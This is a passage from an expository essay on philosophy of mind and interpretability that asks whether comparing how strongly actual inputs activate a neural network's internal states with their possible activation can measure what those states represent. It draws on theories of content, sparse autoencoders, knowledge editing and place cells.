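# Measuring what an AI system's internal states represent by how far actual inputs engage them

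## What it means for an internal state to represent something

Researchers who study artificial neural networks often say that a network's internal states represent things such as the colour red, a dog's snout, the Golden Gate Bridge, or the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. Such claims are common in mechanistic interpretability, which explains what AI systems do by looking for the mechanisms inside them. The notion of representation comes from philosophy and cognitive science, where a representation is something inside a system that stands for something else, usually outside it, and helps the system deal with that thing. One family of proposals would measure what a state represents by comparing how far actual inputs activate it with how far they could. These proposals have no standard formulation, and each presupposes some view of what representing is.

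### From input to activation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one neuron's value counts in the next. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the process, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In symbols,

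a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the incoming values, the w's are the weights, f is the function and a is the neuron's activation. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and a function that replaces any negative sum with zero. Incoming values of 1 and 0.4 give it an activation of 0.6. Incoming values of 0.2 and 1 give a sum of −0.34, and so an activation of zero. The weights are the same both times; only the input has changed.

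During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on a task. The weights then stay fixed, whereas each activation is specific to one input. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) therefore places occurrent attitudes, such as a judgment active at this moment, in a network's activations. He places dispositional attitudes, which are inactive but ready for use, in its weights.

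Language models work the same way on text. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and successive layers revise that list based on the surrounding tokens. At any layer, the list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding writes h(s) for the list that an input s produces, and divides the network at that layer into an upstream part that turns s into h(s) and a downstream part that turns h(s) into an output.

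Interpretability researchers look for meaning in these lists. Early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons might encode visual attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. In larger networks, however, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now think that networks encode such attributes as directions in activation space, each spread over many neurons. The activation of a direction is how far the list h(s) extends along it. Researchers call the neuron or the direction a feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be disentangled into simpler factors, and call the notion "central yet elusive".

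### Vehicle and content

Part of the elusiveness comes from an ambiguity in the word "feature", which the philosopher Iwan Williams pointed out in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. In a 2022 paper on how networks pack many features into few neurons, Elhage and colleagues list "a left-facing curve", which is something in the picture, among the features that might make a neuron fire. The same paper also says that curve detectors, which are parts of the network, turn up reliably in good vision models "and so are a feature".

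Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that represents something, such as a neuron, a direction in activation space or a pattern of activity. The content is the object, property or state of affairs that the vehicle represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content.

The distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle, the part of the model that carries that content, separates two lines of research. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what contents models learn to represent, for instance whether a language model represents causal facts about the world or only the distribution of words. They also ask which parts of the model carry a given content, such as the language of the input. Someone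 can find a promising vehicle and still be wrong about its content.

Vehicles are not always easy to identify either. Researchers often find them with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations in terms of many directions, few of them active at once. Depending on the experimenter's settings, the method yields a few coarse features or many fine ones, and Williams and colleagues see no reason to assume that any one decomposition is the true one. Any measure of how active a feature is therefore depends on which decomposition is used. Harding proposes a different vehicle, the whole pattern of activations across a task, with one list h(s) for each input. Establishing what this pattern represents takes many inputs, though a single h(s) can be right or wrong about a single input.

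### Why correlation is not enough

In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a "representation". *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that on this usage every causal step between input and output qualifies, so the word explains nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) accepts the loose sense as useful engineering vocabulary and objects only when researchers base large conclusions on it, such as that different models are converging on the structure of reality. Neuroscientists also use the word loosely. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen researchers found uses ranging from a mere correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a state that can become active without its original cause, and they could not agree on a definition.

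Smoke is correlated with fire, so it carries information about fire, and someone who sees smoke can be less uncertain about whether something is burning. Yetman makes carrying information the first of four conditions that together suffice for a state to represent something. It is not sufficient alone because it is symmetrical, and fire carries exactly as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. Representation has a direction, since a map represents Toronto but Toronto does not represent the map.

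Correlations are also too common to be enough for representation. A printed map of Toronto carries information about the ink in stock at the factory that made it, but nobody thinks the map represents the ink. Landau and Keren report a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that as models grow, so does the number of possible spurious correlations between their activations and any property a researcher looks for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities that earlier work had reported between models disappeared, though some local ones remained.

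The map represents the streets rather than the ink because its owner navigates by the streets. Yetman argues that if the owner could only use the map to soak up spilled milk, it would still carry information about the streets but would not represent them. The other three conditions therefore require that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables robust behaviour towards the thing represented, and that the state plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Researchers test for this causal part by altering the state and observing the output. The first two of these conditions depend on more than what actually happens. The first concerns what the system could do, and behaviour is robust in Yetman's sense only if it would persist through small changes of circumstance, including changes the system never meets. A measure confined to actual inputs would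 miss these unrealised possibilities.

A correlation leaves no room for error, even when the system uses it. Suppose that a state becomes active whenever a dog is in view, and that a horse in poor light once activates it too. We want to say that the state misrepresented the horse as a dog. But if a state represents whatever activates it, then its content was *dog or horse in poor light*, and it represented the horse correctly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. By the same reasoning, that state represents *fly or bee* and is never incorrect. They hold that the capacity to be incorrect separates a representation from a reflex or any other mere effect.

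This is a problem for attempts to infer what a state represents from how strongly it activates. The horse may activate the state just as strongly as a dog would, in which case the activation value can't be used to tell the error from the correct response.

Misrepresentation also matters in practice, because people who study AI systems want to explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model has treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion may be false, but it makes sense only if some state inside the model can represent a word as a verb when it is a noun.

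Philosophers disagree somewhat about where to place the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Harding lists it as a third criterion, beside information and use, while Yetman's four conditions do not include it. Chalmers thinks it is more a condition that any adequate theory of content has to satisfy than a principle for working out what a state represents, and Millière and Buckner follow him. On that reading, a proposal on which no state could ever be wrong fails as an account of representation, however well it fits the activations.

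### What fixes content

A theory of representation must explain what makes a state represent dogs rather than a broader category that includes both dogs and horses, or dog-shaped patches of light. In Chalmers's classification, most theories appeal to information (what causes the state), use (what the state causes), or both.

Informational theories hold that a state represents what its activity correlates with under the relevant conditions. Closely related causal theories hold that a state represents whatever normally causes it. If a unit in a network typically fires in response to cats, that is a reason to think it represents cats, and much interpretability research relies on this inference. The difficulty is defining "relevant" and "normally" so that they exclude cases such as a horse in poor light activating a state for dogs, without simply declaring those cases errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia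 of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces Fodor's attempt to 1987. He ranks the causes by dependence, so that horses activate the dog state only because dogs do, while dogs' activation of it does not depend on horses.

Functional theories, also known as teleological theories or teleosemantics, replace the correlation in informational theories with a purpose. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. That function comes from a history of selection, which is evolution for an animal and can be training for a network. If the frog's state was selected because it helped frogs catch flies, then it represents flies, and a bee that triggers it causes a malfunction.

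On structural theories, a set of states gets its content from a correspondence between the relations among the states and the relations among the things they represent, as the distances between dots on a map mirror the distances between towns. Millière and Buckner illustrate the idea with Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could map the geometry of its activations onto the board and read off the state of each square. When they altered the activations for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The alteration is an essential part of the evidence because structural correspondences are everywhere, and on these theories a correspondence fixes content only if the system's success depends on it.

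Interpretivists hold that a system's content is whatever the best interpretation of the system assigns to it. In 1974 David Lewis asked how, given all the physical facts about a man named Karl, one could work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Donald Davidson had set the same task a year earlier, but with only behaviour as evidence. For interpretivists, content belongs primarily to the whole system, and a single neuron or direction has it, if at all, only through its role in the interpretation of the whole.

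None of these accounts is generally accepted. Chalmers judges that information-based accounts seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use-based accounts handle abstract concepts better but often don't settle which content a state has, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

### Three things a measure might tell us

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier reaches an activation of 9 on a photograph of a cat. What could we learn from the 9?

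The activation of 9 might bear on whether the neuron has content, which content it has, or how strongly it represents that content. It cannot settle whether the neuron has content, because a neuron that the rest of the network ignores could reach 9 too. It is nearly useless for identifying the content, since even a long record of what activates the neuron may fit *cat*, *fur* and *household pet* equally well. It looks most promising as a measure of how strongly the neuron represents its content, but "how strongly" is ambiguous, as the 9 could reflect how large the cat is, how clear the photograph is or how much the neuron will influence the output. Degree can also mean how fully a state qualifies as a representation. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, whom Williams and colleagues quote, hold that a state can meet the requirements for belief to a greater or lesser extent,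 and that the more fully it meets them, the more it helps to think of it as belief-like. A state could score high in that sense without being active when the network processes the photograph.

Some of an AI system's internal states are active on the inputs it receives, while others would become active only on inputs that may never come. Engagement here means the extent to which actual inputs activate a state. Can a state's engagement, compared with what is possible for it, measure what that state represents?

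## Content that is active now and content that is only stored

To compare a state's actual engagement with its possible engagement, we have to separate the content a system is using now from the content it only stores. Philosophers of mind make the same distinction for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief points out that an adult believes a vast number of things but can have only a few in mind at once. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, the belief may be at the front of her mind, and researchers then call it occurrent. At other times they call it standing, or dispositional, because she still has the belief and it would come to mind if someone asked her about birds.

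### A log of everything a system thinks

Chalmers places occurrent attitudes in a network's activations and dispositional ones in its weights. His example of a dispositional attitude is his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he holds even when he is asleep. If he actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, he is in an occurrent state, which he suggests calling a judgment rather than a belief.

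A neuron's weights determine what it would do even on inputs it is not receiving. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the neurons in one kind of layer as having two sets of weights. The input weights determine which inputs activate the neuron, and the output weights determine what it adds to the model's running list of numbers when it is active. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 and −1, an output weight of 3, and a function that replaces negative sums with zero. Incoming values of 1 and 1 give it an activation of 1, so it adds 3. Incoming values of 0 and 1 give a sum of −1, so it adds nothing. In the second case, the weights still make it true that the neuron would have added 3 if the first value had been 1. Networks rarely store a fact in a single neuron, so a dispositional belief would normally depend on many such conditionals.

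Chalmers wants researchers to build a thought logger, a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal to win the game, a judgment with a credence (subjective probability) of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win it, the goal to make that move, and then the move itself. David Lewis's earlier work on interpreting Karl proposed similar entries of a fixed form, each stating that Karl believes or desires a certain proposition to a certain degree at a certain time.

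A full log of a system's attitudes may be impossible, because one belief arguably yields infinitely many others. If a system believes that Paris is the capital of France, then arguably it also believes, dispositionally, that Paris is the capital of France or the moon is hollow, and so on for every sentence that could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests several ways to shorten the list. The log could contain only the most significant attitudes on some scale, return those that meet a criterion when someone queries it, or contain only occurrent attitudes. An engagement measure relies on much the same restriction as this last option.

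Researchers can already make a crude log of this last kind by running a sparse autoencoder alongside a language model and recording which features are active at each token. In the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, the largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. A log of that size is manageable, but it lists features rather than thoughts. If features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Active features also don't always represent what their labels name. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters its user, but a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery.

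### The work of making a latent content active

One reply in online discussion of Chalmers's paper was that the list never ends because his definition ignores how much computation, and what kind, a system needs to turn a dispositional attitude into an occurrent one. Imagine two networks that both answer "yes" when asked whether the sentence "Paris is the capital of France or the moon is hollow" is true. The first looks up a stored fact about Paris and then applies a general circuit for simple logic, which would work for any sentence joined by "or". The second has stored the whole sentence and looks it up directly. A log of dispositional attitudes would contain the same entry for both networks, even though they would differ on other questions. For example, if the moon is replaced by Mars, the second network may have no answer.

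The distinction between active and stored content becomes a matter of degree if we count the steps needed to make the content active. If each lookup and each inference counts as one step, a judgment that the system is making now needs no further steps. The fact about Paris needs one, and the disjunction about the moon needs two for the network that has to work it out. That the capital of France has five letters might need six or seven. A theorem that follows from axioms the system has stored could need billions, more than the system will ever carry out. Chalmers's definition puts all of these except the current judgment in one class, but some are far closer to being active than others. Human beliefs seem to vary in a similar way, since standing beliefs, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "do not all have the same standing".

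A researcher could then log only the attitudes that require less than some chosen amount of computation. This makes the log finite only if the computation counted includes reading the question. If every "or" added one unit regardless of what came after it, infinitely many disjunctions would still require only 2 units each. But longer sentences take more computation to read, and only finitely many are short enough to process within a fixed limit.

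The reply that raised the problem gave this repair only lukewarm support. Anyone who has worked out the required computation in terms of lookups and logic circuits has already described the circuits, so it is unclear what calling an attitude "dispositional" adds. This is a good objection when researchers know the circuits, but when they don't, they might still estimate the computation from outside, for instance by counting the intermediate steps a model has to write out before it answers correctly. The estimate would be rough because, as Chalmers notes, such written steps often reflect the internal process inaccurately.

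### Evidence that weights store content

Dividing active content by stored content makes sense only if networks store content. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory assumes that networks can come to represent their training data, or general features of it, and asks what the vehicles of those representations are. He argues against expecting a single kind of vehicle or a single format, and says we should separate the contents stored in the weights from the contents of the activations. He also finds content in the distances between a language model's activations.

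These distances matter because of attention heads, the components that relate each token to others. An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is 5 for (1, 2) and (3, 1), and 0 for (1, 2) and (−2, 1). It reflects a relation between two activations that neither has alone. Mallory holds that such a relation represents something only if an operation in the system uses it. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress what they have read into a single list. They have no operation for comparing the lists for different words, so they cannot use any information implicit in the relations between those lists.

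The content available to a system depends on its operations as well as its stored numbers. For example, two layers could have the same number of active features, but the layer that follows could use the relations among those features in only one case. A measure computed one feature at a time would give both layers the same score.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets stricter conditions for crediting a network with stored content. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's (1990) notion of tacit knowledge. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that guides the system's behaviour, even though the system doesn't represent the rule explicitly. Tacit knowledge requires more than conforming to a rule but less than explicit knowledge, such as that of the expert system Cyc, which consults a knowledge base that people programmed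 in advance. A network that correctly classifies cats and dogs conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, but it may conform equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat. We can't tell from its answers alone which rule, if either, describes what happens inside it.

Davies's main test is causal. Suppose a network answers "Paris" both to "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". It may have memorised each sentence separately, or it may use one mechanism for every sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another for every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies calls such a mechanism a causal common factor, and he would credit a network with tacit knowledge only if it has mechanisms of this kind. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by intervening on the network, even when its behaviour is the same in both. Altering the Eiffel Tower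 mechanism changes all the answers about the tower, whereas altering one memorised pair changes only one answer.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not meet his conditions. One condition was that inputs with the same meaning must share a property that sends them to the same mechanism, but such networks represent "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". Budding argues that similarity is enough. Language models assign similar lists of numbers to words with similar meanings, and she thinks this can guide related inputs towards similar processing.

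Her evidence comes from Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts alone, as expected if the edit had changed a common factor. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where the original method had located the fact. Chalmers points out that the edit seems to work in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model does not answer "the Eiffel Tower".

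I would not want to rest a count of stored facts on edits this uneven.

Davies's test is still useful in principle, because it distinguishes the two networks that give the same answers about Paris and the moon. If someone edits the stored fact so that Lyon becomes the capital, the network that derives the disjunction from that fact should stop affirming it, while the network that stored the disjunction whole should continue to affirm it. On this criterion, a content counts as stored only if it has its own mechanism, and most of the infinitely many disjunctions don't have one. The list of stored contents would then be finite without anyone having to choose a cutoff, provided that researchers could tell the mechanisms apart.

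### Three versions of the measure

An engagement measure can take at least three forms. This division is a reconstruction from work that is mostly about other questions, and it is not based on any single author's definition.

The share version applies to a whole layer, or a whole network, on one input:

share = number of active states / number of available states.

The strength version applies to one state on one input:

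strength = activation / maximum activation.

If the neuron that reached 9 on a photograph of a cat can reach at most 12, its strength on that photograph is 0.75.

The information version applies to one state over many inputs:

information = bits carried about actual inputs / bits that could be carried.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a state is on when a photograph shows a dog and off otherwise. If half of the photographs show dogs, the state carries one bit per photograph, which is the most an on-off state can carry, and it scores 1. If only one photograph in ten shows a dog, the state is easier to predict, so it carries about 0.47 bits and scores 0.47.

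The three versions can give different results for the same state. A neuron that stays at its maximum for every input has a strength of 1 but carries no information about the input. A photograph can drive one feature to full strength while almost every other feature in the layer is at zero, so the strength is high but the share of active features is low.

All three versions need a denominator, and both maximum activation and capacity (the bits a state could carry) are harder to find than these examples suggest. For the share version, the problem is that there are endlessly many dispositional attitudes. If every one counted as an available state, the share would be zero whatever the system was doing. Counting an autoencoder's features instead avoids this, since any one autoencoder has a finite number of them.

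The share version also needs a rule for what counts as active. An autoencoder sets most features to exactly zero, so any value above zero can count. Many of a network's own units take small non-zero values most of the time, so for them the share depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

### Counting the same layer twice

Even with a finite count and a clear threshold, the share depends on how researchers divide the layer into states. Suppose a researcher trains an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16,000 features on one layer of a language model and gives the model a sentence. Sixty features are active, so the share is 60/16,000, or 0.375%. A colleague uses a dictionary of 64,000 features for the same layer and sentence and finds 90 active, so the share is 90/64,000, or about 0.14%. Although the language model hasn't changed, the number of active features has risen by half and the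 share has fallen by more than half.

The share falls because a larger dictionary tends to make finer distinctions. Where the small dictionary has one feature for dogs, the large one may have separate features for 22 breeds. A sentence about a poodle activates one feature in either dictionary, but in the large one the other 21 breed features are inactive and still count in the denominator.

Comparing inputs within a single dictionary gives consistent figures, but the result may change with a different dictionary. Suppose the large dictionary splits animal features finely and leaves legal ones mostly unchanged. A passage that mentions many dog breeds might then activate fewer features than a contract does under the small dictionary, but more under the large one.

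The share of Claude 3 Sonnet's states that are active depends heavily on what we count as a state. If we count the autoencoder's 34 million units, about 100 are active, or roughly 0.0003%. The autoencoder was describing a list of numbers that Chalmers puts at over 10,000 entries per token. If we counted those entries as the states, and any nonzero entry as active, the share would probably be close to 100%.

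Brains pose the same difficulty. Mace observes in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that neuroscientists often define representational vehicles loosely, as neurons, spikes, electrical or chemical processes, or other patterns of neural activity. Counting spikes would give a different share than counting neurons, even for the same brain at the same moment. The strength version doesn't require a total number of states, but someone must still decide which state to measure.

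### The case for the measure

The best argument for measuring engagement is that it excludes contents that nothing ever activates. A theorist can attribute endlessly many disjunctive beliefs to a system, and a researcher can label a feature that stays at zero across a billion tokens of text. Neither attribution counts on an engagement measure until some input activates the state.

Measuring which content is active helps explain particular outputs. A language model may have stored a lot about explosives, and explaining why it gave a certain answer about fertiliser requires knowing whether it used that information. Researchers can check this in the model's activations, but not in its stored content, which is the same whichever answer it gives.

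The argument is limited, however, because surplus contents, like the frog's *fly or bee*, can also attach to states that inputs do activate. If a system never receives a photograph of a Martian, *cat* and *cat or Martian* fit its cat neuron equally well. To choose between them, we would have to ask how the neuron would respond to a Martian.

### What an inactive state can mean

The first serious objection to the measure is that a state's meaning seems to depend on what the state would do, including in situations that never arise. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, illustrate this with the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A builder who allows an extra week for a job may accept, when planning, that the work will run late without believing it. Beliefs respond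 to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. We find out which an agent has by changing the stakes or the evidence and seeing what happens.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes, small models trained to read properties off a network's activations, can distinguish belief from acceptance, because both may influence the output and occur across many subjects. The same doubt applies to measuring engagement. A state with the content *the work will run late* could be equally active whether the system believes or accepts it, and the difference would lie in how the system would respond if the stakes changed.

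Chalmers found that a system's stock of beliefs is endless, and a single belief may likewise involve more dispositions than any run of inputs could exercise. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* uses the example of the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone with this belief is disposed to draw the conclusions it entails, such as that there is something in the fridge and that there is beer in the house, and the list of such dispositions can go on indefinitely.

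Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests that judgments are occurrent and beliefs are dispositional, that there is no such thing as occurrent belief, and that a person can have either a judgment or the matching belief without the other. He describes someone who sincerely endorses a claim every time she thinks about it, while her decisions, automatic reactions and spontaneous remarks mostly go against it. If we measured engagement only when the question came up, we would find a strong and reliable judgment, and we might wrongly conclude that she had the belief. Similarly, a language model's answer to some questions depends on how the user phrases the prompt, and Chalmers suggests that the model then makes different judgments at different times without having a stable belief.

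Someone who favours the measure could accept all this and make the smaller claim that dispositions determine what a state represents, while engagement measures only how active that content is at the moment. This position is consistent, but it means that engagement can't be used to find out what the content is.

It also has difficulty with inactive states, which can be informative too. When a reliable smoke alarm is quiet, people in the house can infer that there is probably no fire. In the earlier example, a state is on exactly when a photograph shows a dog, and one photograph in ten does. The state provides about 3.3 bits of information when it is on and only about 0.15 bits when it is off, since a photograph without a dog was likely anyway. But it is off nine times as often, so over many photographs the off state accounts for about 29% of the information provided. The strength version gives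 an inactive state a score of zero, and the share version leaves it out of the active count. The information version includes inactivity, but only as part of an average over many inputs.

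## Theories on which representation comes in degrees

Any measure of what a state represents assumes that something about representing comes in degrees. Engagement could be what varies, but philosophers who treat representation as graded have mostly meant other quantities, such as how closely a system's internal structure matches the world, how much its activity depends on what is present, or how well a concept fits a particular thing. Some of these can rise while engagement falls.

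### How closely a structure matches its target

Structural theories rely on a correspondence that can be more or less complete. A map that preserves more of the relations among a town's buildings, such as which of two buildings is closer to a third, is more similar in structure to the town.

Maps also differ in how finely they divide things up. Suppose two maps show the same five cities at the same distances and use darker dots for larger cities. The map with two shades only lets a reader tell large cities from small ones, while the one with three also distinguishes fairly large cities from the largest. The number of values that a part of the representation can take is called state space granularity.

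A more detailed representation isn't necessarily more accurate. The prediction that a friend will order green jasmine tea is more detailed than the prediction that they will order tea, but if the friend orders black tea with vanilla, only the vaguer prediction is correct. Detail also doesn't help a user who can't use it. A walker who can't read contour lines navigates no better with a map that has them than with one that doesn't.

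If structural similarity is graded in these ways, simple detectors may just be structural representations with very little structure. A car that beeps when an obstacle is near has a detector with two values. If the pitch rises as the obstacle gets closer, differences in pitch correspond to differences in distance, and a designer could keep adding pitches indefinitely. Some philosophers conclude that detectors and structural representations differ only in degree. Artiga (2026) calls the opposing view "structuralism". On this view, structural representations are a distinctive kind of mechanism, and clear cases of representation, because a system exploits a correspondence to accomplish a task. If structuralism is right, extra pitches don't make the warning sound any more of a representation unless something uses the differences between them, as a driver does by braking harder when the pitch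 is higher.

### Correspondences inside language models

Researchers have found many internal structures in language models that correspond to structures in the world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that prompts naming similar colours produce somewhat similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark used a probe to read the approximate locations of landmarks and dates of events from a model's activations. These findings seem to answer an argument by Bender and Koller (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to reply, and they argued that it could never represent coconuts because it has only dealt with signals. A defender of language models can say that a system trained only on text may still have an internal structure that matches the world outside the text.

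Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, thinks this reply is too quick, because some correspondences are coincidences and others are side effects. The way people use colour words mirrors the relations among colours, so a model that tracked only the words would develop an internal structure that matched the colours too. A correspondence gives the model's states content about the world only if the model exploits it.

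Williams divides exploitation into two parts. The first requires later processing to be causally sensitive to the internal relations in question. If neurons differed in colour, the differences might happen to match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Language models do seem to respond to some relations among their activations. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that models name a capital by adding a list of numbers to the activations for a country, which changes the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list while a model was processing "China", its answer tended towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism is probably more complicated than addition.

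The model's success must also depend on how well its internal structure matches the thing represented. Distances among the activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog's brain might be sensitive to the distances among its own patterns, but the match with the asteroids doesn't affect whether the frog catches flies.

To apply this condition to a language model, we need to know what counts as success. Williams says this depends on how the model was trained. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model to predict the next token, so success means producing probable text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. If the raters reward true answers, truth becomes part of the task. Suppose Poland moved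 its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model that had only been pre-trained would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because people would go on writing that, but a model trained to give true answers would fail if it gave the same answer.

The task alone doesn't determine which correspondence the model uses, because a model might use the real relations between countries and capitals as a step towards predicting text. Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would adjust the model's activations to match the real relations more closely, then separately adjust them to match the statistics of the words, and compare the effects on performance. The experiment requires cases where the two structures differ. For instance, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

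Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out part of such a test. They pushed two models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at saying which country the city was in. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models had only been pre-trained, and that they didn't test the rival correspondence with word statistics. So the experiment makes it more plausible that text-only models represent places, but doesn't establish it.

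An engagement score also cannot establish whether a correspondence meets the exploitation requirement. On a prompt about Warsaw, the same activations may match both the map of Europe and the statistics of the words, and their engagement is the same whichever correspondence the model relies on. We could tell which one it relies on only by changing the match and observing the effect on performance.

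### Activity that doesn't depend on the input

A state is decoupled to the extent that its activity doesn't depend on current stimulation. This too can vary by degrees. Suppose a system estimates the temperature of a room by correcting what it expects in the light of a thermometer reading:

estimate = expectation + w × (reading − expectation).

If the system predicts 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 30, a weight w of 0.8 gives an estimate of 28, and a weight of 0.1 gives 21. Both estimates are about the room, but the second depends far more on the system's prediction. Predictive processing is a theory on which the brain continually predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. On this theory, the brain adjusts such weights according to its estimate of how reliable each error is.

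Brain areas also differ in how decoupled they usually are. Activity in the retina depends mostly on the light that reaches it. Activity in the primary visual cortex depends on light too, but Chong and colleagues (2016) could read an object's rotation from that activity even though the images contained no information about the rotation. The default mode network, a set of regions involved in daydreaming and planning, is most active when people aren't attending to their surroundings.

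Many philosophers treat decoupling, a state's ability to guide behaviour when its object is absent, as a mark of representation. Such a state seems to stand in for its object, while one that only passes on a stimulus looks like another step in a causal chain. This is a problem for the engagement measure, which counts only the activity that actual inputs produce. If decoupling makes a state a representation, then greater engagement by the present input may mean less representation. In a brain, for example, the retina would score near the top of the measure and the default mode network near the bottom.

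A defender of the measure might deny that representation itself comes in degrees. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio proposed in 1994 that it does, with states becoming more representational the more computation the system needs to turn its sensory input into something usable. But one can accept that decoupling varies and reject this further claim, just as one can accept that maps vary in detail without thinking that a detailed map is more of a map. The conflict remains, however, because the measure would still give its lowest scores to some of the clearest examples of representation.

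### A rat planning a route

A better reply is that engagement determines which content a state has, while decoupling shows that it has content at all. We can test this on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each most active when an animal is in a particular location. According to Williams, the cells for adjacent locations tend to have strong excitatory connections, and in several models of route planning the network can go "offline" and use these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

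A rat might reach a fork in a maze that has food in a corner the rat has visited before. The cell that used to fire when the rat was in that corner fires now, and the rat sets off towards the food. We can tell that the cell represents the corner because we know where it fired while the rat was exploring; its activity at the fork alone wouldn't show this. So the reply is partly right, because past engagement identifies the content. The cell's role in planning shows that it does more than react to the corner.

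But the engagement that identifies the content happened earlier. While the rat is at the fork planning how to reach the corner, the present input mainly engages the cell for the fork. Measuring engagement at that moment would wrongly pick out the fork instead of the corner.

When the cell is scored over many moments, its firing during planning lowers the score. Suppose the rat spends equal time in ten places, and the cell fires whenever the rat is in the food corner and never anywhere else. The cell then carries about 0.47 bits of information about where the rat is. Now suppose the rat also plans routes to the food, so that the cell fires a tenth of the time when the rat is elsewhere. It now carries only about 0.28 bits, so its score has fallen by 40% even though the cell has become more useful.

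Engagement also can't account for everything the rat uses. The rat needs to know which places are next to each other, and this information is in the connections between cells rather than in the activity of any one cell. Edward Tolman reported in 1938 that rats that had learned a roundabout route switched immediately to a more direct one when he blocked the familiar path. If a direct path crosses a spot the rat has never visited, and some cell stands for that spot during planning, the cell can't have got its content from input from the spot. The content would have to come from the cell's connections to the cells for neighbouring places.

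Decoupling from the input is evidence of content only if the system uses the decoupled activity, as the rat does when it plans. A neuron that fires at random, for example, is completely independent of the input but represents nothing.

One could instead count activity with internal causes as engagement. The corner cell would then score highly at the fork, but the measure would no longer compare a state's possible activity with the activity that actual inputs produce. It is more defensible to say that a history of engagement helps determine a state's content, at least for states that inputs have activated, and that the current amount of engagement doesn't measure that content.

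### Intentionality as a continuum

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality." Sims argues in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that intentionality runs from a weak form in simple organisms to a strong form in human thought, with no sharp boundary between them. He is replying to Fred Adams, who holds that bacteria and plants lack cognition because cognition requires states with conceptual content.

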